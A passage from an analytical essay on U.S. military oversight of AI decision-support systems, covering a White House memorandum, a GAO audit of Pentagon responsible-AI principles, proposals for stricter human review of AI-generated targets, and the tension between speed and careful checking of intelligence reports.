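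The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum will make fielded systems "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear lines of accountability. Those are sensible aims, but a chatbot can follow its user's instructions perfectly and still misread a manifest. The memorandum's assurance provisions include stopping vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval, which protects the military from losing a tool but doesn't prevent it from believing the tool's mistakes.

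The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable at every level, but that passage concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties rather than the accuracy of intelligence. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* complains that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect even those rights. EPIC is a privacy group and a critic of the policy, but its complaint is reasonable, because officials who are told to be accountable still need to know what to check.

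### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Pentagon also has its own principles for responsible AI, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how well it was carrying them out. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 14 October, the Pentagon's AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies are supposed to find the people and money to follow it. The AI office lost some standing in August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the research and engineering chief instead of having it report directly to the deputy secretary.

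The auditors' figures on empty posts and unfinished work show that the central part of this system is weak. The working council, where the department's components are supposed to solve problems together, stopped meeting for months because its organisers had other work, including guidance on generative AI. Military Times reports that officials from four components told GAO more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap.

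The principles are also not binding rules. In an NPR article republished by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". A reviewer who cites them to delay a report is therefore in a weaker position than one who can cite an order.

GAO's survey of ten AI projects found more mixed results. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), nine of the ten components had set up or begun setting up oversight bodies, and seven said they would continuously monitor their system's outputs. NPR reports that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain why three officials didn't know about monitoring.

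The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's January strategy and the war with Iran, so it can't show how the push for speed affected oversight, although GAO updated its summaries of the projects to March 2026. The ten projects are also a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the working council a charter, with defined duties and a schedule of meetings, and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR. That was only eight days after publication, so it is too early to call it a refusal. The main question is how many errors reviewers catch, and the Pentagon could carry out both recommendations without anyone measuring that.

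### The dispute over stricter review

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. Under their proposal, one person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. People would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and lawyers would review the systems as they review weapons. The military would also keep logs and readable records of each system's reasoning.

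The proposal for a named person looks especially good. Military Times reports that Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, told a 2025 hearing that the Pentagon has plenty of leaders but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". The accountability experiment with students suggests that it matters what the person is accountable for. An officer judged on accuracy has a reason to open the manifest, which he would have a reason to skip if his superiors counted finished reports instead.

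Reviewing every target carefully would take a large staff. If Maven really can produce 1,000 recommendations an hour and each takes 15 minutes to check, 250 people would have to work at once to keep up, and that covers only one stage. Supporters of strict review could reply that the military shouldn't generate targets faster than it can check them. Opponents would say this gives up much of the software's advantage.

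These proposals might not have covered the Chinese ship, because they focus on targets and lethal force. Review rules for written intelligence would need to apply to any report that could justify an armed operation.

Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is the greater risk to national security. A memo he signed on 28 September applies this view to counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Officials must sign an explanation for every request they reject, and legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days.

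After the deadly drone attack in Kuwait, there is a strong case for approving counter-drone weapons quickly, because they can't protect anyone while they await approval. But the memo concerns approval of equipment and does not change the rules for using it. The case for speed is much weaker for a cargo ship, because an aircraft can follow it while someone reads the manifest.

Another objection is that human control can make a system less safe. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. They remain responsible but mostly watch, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

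Kahn is right that a rule requiring a person somewhere in the process can create a false sense of security, but her example of a catapult launch doesn't transfer well to threat reports. A launch is a narrow physical task that engineers can test repeatedly, whereas a chatbot may face a different cargo, ship and set of documents each time. Kahn wants militaries to use testing, doctrine and rigorous training, which they can impose on their users more easily than a company can.

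Owen Daniels of CSET similarly told Military Times that human judgment over a military AI system requires people to understand its limits through testing and training. Testing and training happen before an operation, so they need not slow an urgent decision, though they do delay the first use of a new model. Hegseth aims to put models into service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for them.

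Both sides have little data. To settle the matter for a particular kind of report, the Pentagon would need to know how many errors its reviewers catch, how many true reports they hold up and how much harm the delays do. It could measure the first two by giving reviewers a mix of correct reports and reports with planted errors.

Hegseth's rule for counter-drone requests, which requires a signed explanation from an official who denies one, could be the model for a simple improvement. The Pentagon could require the officer who approves an armed boarding to sign an explanation listing the raw reporting that the officer had opened.
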